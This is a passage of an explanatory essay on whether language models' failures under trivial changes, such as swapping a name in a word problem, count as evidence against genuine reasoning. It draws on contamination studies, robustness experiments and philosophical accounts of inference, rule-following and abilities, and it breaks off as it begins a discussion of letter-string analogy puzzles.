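# Whether failures under trivial input changes count as evidence against genuine reasoning in language models

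## The dispute and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, solve many problems that people solve by reasoning. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the models reason too, and much of the disagreement concerns one kind of mistake. Suppose a school problem says that Maya picks 14 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, then gives 9 to a neighbour, and asks how many she has left. A model correctly answers 33. Someone then changes only the name, from Maya to Priyanka, and the model answers 19, the result of leaving out Monday's apples.

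A model may solve an arithmetic problem and then get it wrong when someone changes a name in it, even though the name doesn't affect the answer. Some people conclude that the model never worked the problem out and only reproduced something from its training data. Others reply that people also make mistakes on easy questions, and nobody takes that as proof that people cannot think.

An item is one question for a model or a person, in one exact wording, so the Maya problem and the Priyanka problem are two items. A trivial change is any change to an item that looks slight to a human reader. An irrelevant change is a trivial change that leaves the correct answer, or the steps that lead to it, unchanged. Swapping the names is an irrelevant change.

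### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The word "strawberry" may enter the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer string until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, which consists mostly of predicting the next token in trillions of words of text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a fallacy to conclude from this that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason, because that treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does.

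Chatbots usually sample their output, which means the program draws each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. In February 2026, the AI start-up Opper saw this when it asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get the car washed. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. According to Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), 11 models chose correctly on the first try, but only five did so in all ten repeats. At least six of the 11 therefore also got the question wrong. In a survey of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose to drive.

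*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that in small open models, the probability of a token given the same input varies slightly with the type of graphics processor and the number of requests the processor handles together.

A model that solves the apple problem nine times in ten, whatever the name, can still appear to fail because the name changed. If it is asked each version once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that it passes with Maya and fails with Priyanka. Someone who tried a hundred such problems would expect about nine of these apparent failures, and about nine cases in the opposite direction, even though the names made no difference. To show that the name caused the difference, one has to ask both versions many times and compare the success rates.

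Models do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps down. A chain of thought is text that a model produces before its final answer. In the apple problem it might contain "28 on Tuesday", then "42 in all", then "42 minus 9". Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results. Without such text, the model has to reach the answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube, while a model with a chain of thought tried a pencil, coffee beans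 and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

Reasoning models are language models with an extra stage of training that teaches them to write long chains of thought. Part of that training typically rewards the model when its final answer passes a check, which is often possible in mathematics and programming. By 2025 such models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and they are now the mainstream. Their name does not settle whether they genuinely reason, though. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that whether the written steps are logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, so a tidy chain of thought is weaker evidence of reasoning than a student's tidy proof.

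### Contamination

Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with known answers. Many benchmarks are public and training data come from all over the internet, so a model's training data may include test items or close copies of them. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can succeed by recall, producing a stored answer because the item resembles one in its training data. A model can also succeed by a general procedure, which solves all items of a kind by their structure rather than their resemblance to stored examples. Recall and a general procedure can give the same answer to an item that was in the training data.

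Developers seldom publish their training data, so the evidence for contamination is mostly indirect. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small open models for signs that they had memorised GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school word problems. An older model used as the baseline scored 1.3% on this measure, while Falcon3-3B-Instruct, the worst of the four, scored 78.1%. With a minimal change to the wording of the problems, the score fell to 0.0% for every model. This is strong evidence that the models had stored the text of GSM8K, but weaker evidence about how they solved the problems, since a model can have memorised a problem and also be able to work it out.

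Contamination affects larger systems too. The sceptical *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives it as a main reason to distrust benchmark scores as proof of general ability. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best systems scored near 80% on it before OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark.

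In a milder form of the worry, a model has never seen the test item but has seen thousands like it. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason through its next problem, while the second may need little more than muscle memory. Changing names and numbers is therefore a less clean test than it appears, because the Priyanka problem may not be new to a model that has trained on the Maya problem. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, suggest that such a minor variant might reasonably count as contamination itself, and say it is murky how much novelty a fair test needs.

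### Competence and performance

Competence is a system's capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows arithmetic is still competent even if nerves make her fail an exam. Performance is how well the system's actual behaviour meets the standard. A student who copies from his neighbour performs well but may have no competence.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and the wording here follows Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They chose this wording because the usual definition of competence, as internal knowledge, invites the objection that only people know things. They also observe that researchers who study people use the distinction to explain away both successes and failures, while those who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away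 successes. But a model's failure can also mislead, when an auxiliary factor, something outside the competence being tested, lowers its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not prove its absence.

### The robustness argument

The robustness argument runs from failure under trivial changes to the absence of a cognitive capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues, who call it the robustness strategy, set it out in three steps, which in slightly plainer words are these:

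1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should become less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains the model's successes.

In the apple case, the capacity is school arithmetic and the failed task is the problem about Priyanka. The third step is weaker than many of the claims people base on the argument. It lowers confidence by an unstated amount but does not rule the capacity out. It also mainly concerns the successes. The wrong answer about Priyanka matters because it gives a reason to re-examine how the model reached the right answer about Maya.

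Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that he has learned arithmetic, then hears that he scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The student may have been cheating, or the tutor may have been reusing questions and the student memorised the answers. Either explanation now fits his results better than the idea that he understands arithmetic.

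Almost anyone would agree with the tutor, because the student fails completely on every test except those from one person. The second step of the argument requires much less, only that the model get a single task wrong. If the student had scored 95% with his own tutor and 92% with everyone else, the tutor would have attributed the difference to unfamiliar phrasing or a bad afternoon. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can help show what a model can do, but they deny that it is decisive, largely because a failure may have another explanation that is at least as good.

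### Three conclusions from one failure

People who point to such failures may be drawing any of three conclusions, and they do not always say which.

The boldest conclusion is that the model does not reason at all. Grzankowski and colleagues quote a user who decided, after models had failed a riddle, that AI was "still at the point of pure regurgitation". This conclusion covers everything the model does, including its responses to problems nobody has tried on it yet. It also depends on how one defines reasoning, and some philosophical accounts define it so strictly that no test score could be enough to show it.

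A narrower conclusion is that the model's successes on this kind of item did not come from reasoning. The tutor suspects the same of the student, who may still reason well elsewhere, such as in chess. This conclusion is also easier to test. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes taking problems that a model has answered correctly, changing one number so that the right answer changes, and checking whether the model still gives the old answer. If Maya instead picks 15 apples on Monday, the right answer becomes 36, and a model that still gives 33 is probably recalling the original answer.

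Sometimes the test finds a mixture of memory and reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions that they could answer from the document alone. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. Memory was evidently helping with some of the original questions, but the significant drops on arithmetic questions were about 5 to 7 percentage points, far too small to suggest that memory had supplied all the answers.

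The remaining possibility is that the model reasons, but unreliably. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish this from inability and describe it as performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured it with 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Occasional lapses could account for most of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four variants right only about 89% of the time. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, which is a different problem from failing to reason about their content.

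Evidence that a model reasons unreliably need not be evidence that it does not reason at all. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 1,000 school problems, both in their original form and with changes such as new names and numbers. With a chain of thought, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and the model's answers went from right to wrong on 1.8% of the problems. Those failures show some unreliability (or some unlucky sampling). They hardly support the idea that the model was reciting memorised answers, because such answers are generally wrong once the numbers change, and a model that relied on them should have failed far more often. A sceptic can still say that the model had practised on thousands of similar problems, but that argument rests on the model's training, and the 1.8% adds little support.

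Results are less favourable on other tests and for other models. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which covers school mathematics in several languages, changing only the names lowered scores slightly, but new numbers combined with irrelevant context lowered them by at least 6.5 points for every model except the best one, Gemini 3.0 Pro. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined small open models, several of them from 2024, that had done worse on varied school problems than on the originals. For two of them, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, it found no explanation except the repetition of patterns from training. For the smaller gemma-2b, the gap vanished when the worked examples in the prompt had a clearer structure. The same drop in score can therefore support the recall explanation for one model and a milder explanation for another, a difference that a verdict on language models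 in general misses.

The main reply to the robustness argument is the parity argument, which is that people also fail when a problem's wording or content changes in ways that should not matter, and we still credit them with reasoning. On this view, comparable failures should not lead us to deny that a model reasons, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

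## What "genuine reasoning" means in these arguments

How much the wrong answer about Priyanka counts against a model depends partly on whether invariance is part of what reasoning is or only a usual sign of it. Invariance means that irrelevant changes to an item don't affect whether a system solves it. If invariance is part of reasoning, as having three sides is part of being a triangle, then a system that lacks it does not reason. If it is only a usual sign, as fever is of flu, then a system could reason without it, and its absence is evidence to be weighed.

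At least four accounts of reasoning are in play in this dispute, and they treat invariance differently.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) uses "inference" to mean reasoning from beliefs to beliefs. In its main example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Inference requires more than some thoughts causing another. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The man has not inferred the second thought from the first.

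Boghossian's taking condition is that a thinker infers a conclusion from premises only if he takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The condition covers reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, even if quickly, but not automatic processing below awareness. It also allows for bad reasoning, since a thinker can take premises to support a conclusion when they do not.

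On this account, invariance usually accompanies reasoning but isn't required for it. If a woman solves the apple problem on Monday because she sees how the numbers relate to the answer, she has reasoned, even if the same problem with different names confuses her on Tuesday.

This account makes it hard for machines to count as reasoning, for a reason that has little to do with their mistakes. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that robots of a certain kind cannot reason because they have no attitudes towards propositions as such. They cannot ask themselves whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. Anyone who thinks this is true of language models should deny that they reason, even if they never fail when a test item is changed. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*,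 also start from how models work. They examine the random process by which models complete text, and describe its resemblance to human abduction (inference to a likely explanation) as an appearance.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that the condition demands too much of reasoners. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, every reasoner needs the concept of support, but small children and animals seem to reason without it. There is also a regress if the belief about support is a further premise, because the thinker must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which adds another premise, and so on. McHugh and Way find it more plausible that a reasoner merely treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, which means using them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did. A language model could meet that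 requirement much more easily than the requirement to have a belief about support.

Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) also rejects the taking condition as a test for theories of inference. He proposes that a theory should instead explain why it is so odd to draw a conclusion while judging that the premises do not support it. For example, someone might infer from her horoscope that she will pass an exam and add that horoscopes are no evidence about exams. Hlobil's proposal doesn't make invariance part of inference either.

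### Following a rule

Boghossian favours the view that to infer is to follow a rule of inference. He discusses the philosopher John Broome's definition, in which a reasoner says the contents of her premises to herself and applies a rule to them to construct a conclusion, which becomes the content of a new attitude. Boghossian accepts this definition except for the requirement of saying things to oneself. In the rain example, the rule is modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q".

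The rule explains why inferences generalise. Boghossian would make the same inference about a Malament–Hogarth space-time, a notion from relativity theory, as he does about wet streets, even if he barely knew what that term meant. He did not learn the two inferences separately.

Following a rule takes more than acting in accordance with it. Someone whose policy is to answer emails at once follows it when she replies because of it, while a bored colleague may reply just as quickly without having any policy. Boghossian finds this "because" hard to explain. If following a rule means working out what it requires in the present case, it already involves inference, and explaining inference as rule-following is circular. He concludes that rule-following probably can't be analyzed further. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, are more optimistic. In their account, rules built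 into the architecture of a cognitive system guide the transitions between its mental representations, so the thinker would not first have to infer what a rule requires.

Modus ponens and addition work the same way whatever names appear in a problem, but people who follow these rules make mistakes, so their answers can still vary when the names change. A child who forgets to carry a one is adding, though badly. The model that answered 19 apples may likewise have been following the ordinary rules of arithmetic and made a mistake, or it may have been following some other rule for which 19 was the right result.

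### Kripke's problem about errors

Saul Kripke made a general version of this difficulty famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes someone who has so far added only small numbers and now works out 68 + 57, getting 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

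An obvious candidate is that she was disposed all along to answer 125, but people who can add are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose this woman tends to forget to carry when a sum has more than six columns. If her rule is whatever function matches her dispositions, she has never made a mistake, because she has always followed an odd rule that includes the forgotten carries. As the philosopher Henry Jackman explains Kripke's objection, a disposition only settles how she would have answered, when what matters is how she should have answered.

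Her rule can be defined as the one she would conform to under ideal conditions, with enough time and attention, only if those conditions can be specified without assuming that her rule was addition. Simply choosing the conditions in which she adds correctly would assume that. The definition of competence has the same weakness, because it also appeals to ideal conditions. A model's defender can blame every failure on poor conditions and a critic can treat every failure as obedience to a different rule, but both would be assuming the point in dispute.

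In practice, some evidence favours one description over the other. Someone who forgot to carry will usually accept the correction when a friend points to the column. If she rejects it, and gives 5 for every sum with large numbers, quaddition starts to look like a serious hypothesis. The corresponding rule for a model would be to count Monday's apples unless the child is called Priyanka. A model that answered 19 in all of a hundred attempts with Priyanka, and 33 with every other name, is unlikely to have slipped every time. If it answered 19 in three attempts out of a hundred whatever the name, it would be natural to call those answers slips.

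Researchers can sometimes look inside the system as well. Millière and Rathkopf discuss small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. After such a network had formed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. The wrong results had a different cause from the right ones, which is a fair reason to call them errors. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why the general method sets the standard rather than the network as a whole, but experimenters can look for this difference in cause as well as checking the answers.

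### A general procedure, and reasoning by degrees

Millière and Rathkopf use a less demanding standard than Boghossian. For them, a model is competent at addition if it has learned a robust strategy that generalises, whether or not people add that way. A model that relied on a large table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it could not do sums missing from the table. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be general. Applied to reasoning, their standard means that a system reasons about items of a given kind if it has a general procedure for them, whatever form the procedure takes.

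Here invariance is part of what reasoning is. A procedure that solves the apple problem by its structure doesn't use the child's name, so changing the name cannot change the result. If the name does affect the procedure, then the procedure doesn't generalize across names. The robustness argument is therefore strongest on this account. The statistical definition of a "genuine reasoner" draws on the same idea, since it holds that irrelevant changes should not affect a model's expected accuracy.

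Even so, the invariance belongs to the procedure, and an experimenter sees only answers. Memorised material can interfere with the output of a general procedure, as it did in the small networks. A failure therefore shows that the system as a whole is not invariant, but it takes further argument to show that the system was not using a general procedure.

Reasoning might also come in degrees. A later work by Boghossian moves toward this view by numbering kinds of inference by their features. Inference in small children is 1.25, and quick, effortless inference in adults is 1.5. In the quick kind, which now includes the rain example, the thinker is aware of both premise and conclusion but doesn't seem to ask explicitly whether one supports the other, or to have a taking state. That is a considerable retreat, since Boghossian had used the rain example to introduce the taking condition.

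Boghossian's numbers distinguish kinds of inference more than degrees of it. A definition by degree, suited to language models, would be that a system reasons about a kind of item to the extent that its answers depend on the items' structure and not on surface wording or stored answers. On this definition, invariance is part of reasoning, but a lapse in invariance means only that the system reasons to a lesser degree. This fits mixed results such as those of *MemoReason*, where models relied partly on memory. If the degree depends instead on features like Boghossian's, such as awareness of the premises, invariance is again a usual sign of reasoning rather than part of it.

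### A lookup machine, a calculator and a person who slips

A thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) tests all these accounts. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. In Block's view the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

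This machine passes any invariance test that fits within its hour. Its list contains the apple problem with Maya, with Priyanka and with every other name and number that a person has time to type, each followed by a sensible reply. Its behaviour is therefore indistinguishable from a reasoner's, and Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he calls *psychologism*. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. This objection is difficult to defend because the machine's replies are all sensible by stipulation.

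Block's machine only has to be logically possible, not practical. He estimates roughly that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. No language model contains such a list. A sceptic about models must suppose that they rely on a far smaller table, which would have gaps, and this makes their behaviour informative.

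Suppose a lookup table covers the apple problem for Monday harvests of 11 to 110 apples and gifts of 1 to 30. It needs only 3,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers, because it can ignore the child's name. It will answer correctly for Maya, Priyanka or anyone else, but it will have no answer when the neighbour receives 31 apples. A general procedure would still work. So near-total failure on unstored items, combined with success on stored ones, is good evidence of lookup, while success with new names shows rather little. Real systems may fall somewhere between a lookup table and a general procedure. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks.

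The following table compares Block's machine with a pocket calculator and with a person who adds well but sometimes slips.

| Account of reasoning | Block's machine | Calculator | Person who slips | Status of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking premises to support a conclusion | Does not reason | Does not reason | Reasons | Usual sign |
| Following a rule | Does not follow the rules of arithmetic | Conforms to them; whether it follows them is disputed | Follows them, with errors | Part of the rule, but only a sign that someone follows it |
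| Having a general procedure | Has none | Has one for sums | Has one, if the slips come from outside it | Part of reasoning |
| Reasoning by degrees (dependence on structure) | Little or none | Some, in a narrow area | A great deal | Part of reasoning, in proportion |

The calculator works as well with 31 apples as with any other number that fits on its display. It is more reliably invariant than the person, yet most people would say that the person reasons and the calculator does not. Someone who defines reasoning by a general procedure can partly explain this, because the calculator has a general procedure for sums but none for word problems. A person has to read the story about Maya, decide that it calls for 14 + 28 − 9, and press the keys. Language models do process the story, so the comparison with calculators counts less against them than it seems to.

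On all four accounts, the person who slips is a reasoner despite her uneven record. A definition that required perfectly invariant behaviour would exclude her and nearly everyone else who has done a page of sums.

### Systematicity and the generality constraint

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of the neural networks of their time, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also gave a philosophical reason to expect invariance from anything that thinks. They argued that human thought is systematic, which means that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others of related structure. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Inference is systematic too, they argued, since people who can conclude "P" from "P and Q and R" can also conclude it from "P and Q". They explained this by supposing that thoughts are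 built from parts, like sentences, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. A mind of this kind that can solve the problem about Maya should be able to solve the one about Priyanka.

As the word "able" indicates, systematicity is a claim about which capacities come together. It doesn't specify how reliably anyone exercises them. Human inference is also less consistent than the "P and Q" example suggests. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that prior exposure and the formulation of a task significantly affect how people do on cognitive tests. If people count as systematic despite this, a model can be somewhat inconsistent and still count as systematic too. But if a model fails with most unfamiliar names, it seems to lack the related capacity itself.

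Gareth Evans proposed a similar requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every other thing *b* they can think about. A system that can represent Maya as picking 14 apples, and can represent Priyanka, should therefore be able to represent Priyanka as picking 14 apples. If it could not, it would have only a stock phrase about Maya and would not understand what it is to pick apples.

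A model can meet the generality constraint and still get the problem wrong, because the constraint concerns whether the model can have a thought, not whether it draws the right conclusion from it. An experimenter could test this by asking how many apples Priyanka picked on Monday. If the model answers 14, and correctly answers similar questions about Tuesday and the neighbour, then as far as anyone can tell from its answers, it meets the constraint and made its mistake later, when drawing the conclusion. If it cannot say who picked what, the critic has a much better case under the constraint.

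### How finely to define the capacity

Whichever account one prefers, one still has to specify which capacity a test is about. Grzankowski and colleagues call this difficulty the specificity problem and use belief as one example. People typically feel bad when evidence contradicts something they believe. On a very fine-grained account, this discomfort is part of what belief is, so a system without it may have no beliefs. On a very coarse-grained account, anything that makes simple assertions or chooses between actions according to context has beliefs, including a chess computer. Human thinkers share many features that may be incidental to belief or reasoning, so listing how a model differs from people does not show which of those features matter.

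Grzankowski and colleagues expect few sceptics to deny that a model has a capacity because of just any departure from the human pattern. They also think even generous observers should accept a catastrophic run of errors as strong evidence that the model lacks the capacity. The disputes concern models between these extremes, which make mistakes unlike those people make on some tasks but match or outperform people on others.

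How much the mistake about Priyanka counts against a capacity depends on how that capacity is described. If the capacity is doing sums, the failure hardly counts against it, because the model correctly subtracted 9 from 28 to get 19. If the capacity is working out which sums a story calls for, the failure counts directly against it, because the model left out Monday's apples. If the capacity is reasoning in general, one omission in one story is a very small part of the evidence. The robustness argument begins with a claim about every type of task for which a capacity is enough, so nobody can apply it before settling which tasks those are.

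A model's defender can define the capacity so narrowly that no failure counts against it. If the capacity is "arithmetic about children called Maya", a wrong answer about Priyanka is not a failure, just as 5 is not a wrong answer if the task is quaddition. A critic can instead define reasoning so strictly that it requires never overlooking a number, a standard that the people who mark the tests would also fail. Both can guard against this by naming the capacity, and the tasks for which it should be enough, before anyone runs the test.

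## Having an ability and failing to show it

A golfer who sinks nearly every short putt doesn't lose that ability when she misses an easy one. The model that got the Priyanka problem wrong may likewise have the ability it failed to show, or it may be more like a beginner whose earlier putts went in by luck. Telling these cases apart requires some account of what an ability is and what can keep it from showing.

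### The conditional analysis

According to the conditional analysis, having the ability to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the counterexample of a golfer who misses a putt. She tried and failed, so the analysis implies that she lacked an ability she plainly had.

On this analysis, people can also count as having abilities they lack. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, but he cannot bring himself to choose. The conditional is therefore true of him even though he is unable to touch the sweets.

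A defender can answer the golf example by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires everything she needs to be in place now. On this reply, the conditional analysis describes only specific abilities, so the golfer lacked the specific ability to make that putt but kept the general one. Arguments about whether models reason mostly concern general abilities. Since chatbots sample their answers, one wrong answer to the Priyanka problem may be no stronger evidence against a general ability than one missed putt.

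Dispositions such as fragility raise a similar problem. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility. Several of them treat abilities as dispositions, which means that abilities can be masked too. Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside a person's control would stop her from acting, there is an ordinary sense in which she is unable to act, even if she keeps the capacity. He is right, and the same is true of models, since a masked ability is of little use to someone who needs a correct answer now. But the robustness argument is about whether a model has the capacity at all, and a model could have it and still fail because something masks it.

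Other accounts allow for some failure. On Jaster's "success view", a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. One missed putt hardly changes that proportion. Simon Kittle adds that an ability is more global the wider the range of circumstances in which a person can exercise it. A model that solved the apple problem only for children with common English names would have a rather local ability.

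### A version for language models

Philosophers have adapted the conditional analysis to language models. In their version, a model has a capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of items whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples and the sampling settings. On this view, a model that fails when it has to answer at once but reliably succeeds when it can write out its steps has the capability.

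A model "tries" to do a task, in the sense used here, if its output is best explained as aimed at that task. This requires no will or intention. One way to check is to vary the details of the item and see whether the answer changes only with those that matter to the task. In the apple problem, the answer should change with the numbers but not with the name. A model instructed to "reply 33 to every question" gets the Maya problem right by accident, but it still replies 33 when the numbers change, which shows that it wasn't attempting arithmetic.

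An evaluator then sets aside the outputs that were not attempts and measures how often the model succeeded on the rest. This makes sense for refusals, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them, even though it seldom tries.

However, this procedure discards the failures under irrelevant changes that the critic wants to count. Changing Maya to Priyanka altered the model's output, so by the behavioural check the model was not trying to do the arithmetic. A model could fail under most name changes and still score perfectly on the few items that remain. Defenders of the analysis do advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of items. It would be safer to report the share of discarded items beside the success rate. If an evaluator discards four items in a thousand, the model's capability is hardly in doubt, but if she discards 600, it covers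 a narrow range of items at best.

The analysis gives no figure for "reliably". More reliable success is stronger evidence, and the threshold depends on the capability. A golfer who sinks nine medium-length putts in ten is superb, but a cashier who adds up only nine bills in ten correctly would soon lose the job. If the task is harmful, a single success may be cause for concern. No sensible threshold for school arithmetic would separate a model that scores 97% from one that scores 95%, but a fall to 40% when the names in the problems are changed would put a model below almost any threshold.

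### What can mask a model's competence

Millière and Rathkopf, whose article appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

The most familiar reason for such a failure is a task demand, an extra skill that a test requires in addition to the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied this with grammar. In one method, they showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better English. In the other, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method gave different and often better results. Answering a question about two sentences takes more than sensitivity to grammar, which is why a four-year-old who speaks fluently may still struggle with questions about verbs.

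Task demands can also make comparisons with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

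A model may also fail because it can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers. Chains of thought allow more computation, but they also require the model to put its steps into words. Geiping and colleagues separated the extra computation from the writing with an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that refines its internal state in repeated rounds without producing text. One test sentence describes someone who makes small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who has to buy larger jars because the [blank] "were too big". After a few rounds, the model preferred "jars" for the blank. After more rounds, it correctly preferred "glow sticks". The model and the sentence were the same throughout, so the early mistake was poor evidence that the model could not work out the answer.

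The third factor is interference between mechanisms. In the small networks that learned clock-face addition, memorised answers disturbed the general method. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can contain several methods for the same sums. If one of those methods is only approximate, it could spoil an answer that the general one would have got right. Similarly, a model that can solve the apple problem might still get it wrong because it has also stored the answer to a close copy.

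A model may also fail because its input doesn't directly show what the question is about. In 2024, many chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. A model receives the word as a few tokens that don't mark the individual letters, whereas a human reader sees each letter. Models do learn spelling from their training text, and most can spell the word out on request, but a model that answers immediately has to recover and count the letters without writing them out. Newer models generally get the question right, often by spelling the word first. The old mistake was therefore weak evidence about whether a model could count to three. A simple test is to type the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter normally arrives as its own token. If a model still counts only two r's, it has trouble with counting as well.

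### When an excuse is a good one

A critic can object that anyone with some imagination can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, such as the name Priyanka or the mention of apples distracting the model. If every failure can be excused this way, the claim that the model has the ability is empty, because no result could count against it. This is a more practical version of the problem with ideal conditions that Kripke's sceptic exploited.

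Developmental psychologists have long dealt with the same difficulty. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy in people and machines, discusses a classic case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that babies might forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Psychologists tested this explanation by measuring how long babies looked at a scene, which requires no reaching, and found signs of the understanding at five months.

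An auxiliary factor is a good excuse for a failure only if there is evidence for the factor apart from that failure, including a reason to think it lies outside the ability being tested. Removing the factor must also restore performance. Hu and Frank's explanation does well on both requirements, because answering questions about sentences is a separate skill from tracking which verb goes with which subject, and models often did better when they didn't have to answer a question. The claim that the name Priyanka distracts the model doesn't excuse its failure until someone shows that the name also disrupts the model's work on other tasks, or that the model recovers when the distraction is removed.

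The remedy also must not supply the skill being tested. If a prompt includes the reminder "don't forget Monday's apples", a correct answer shows very little, since the test was whether the model could decide which numbers to include. It helps if the defender predicts where the model will still fail. Someone who blames the failures on counting, for example, should expect them to persist wherever the model has to count without help.

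### The letter-string dispute

These requirements can be hard to apply, as a long argument over letter puzzles shows. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

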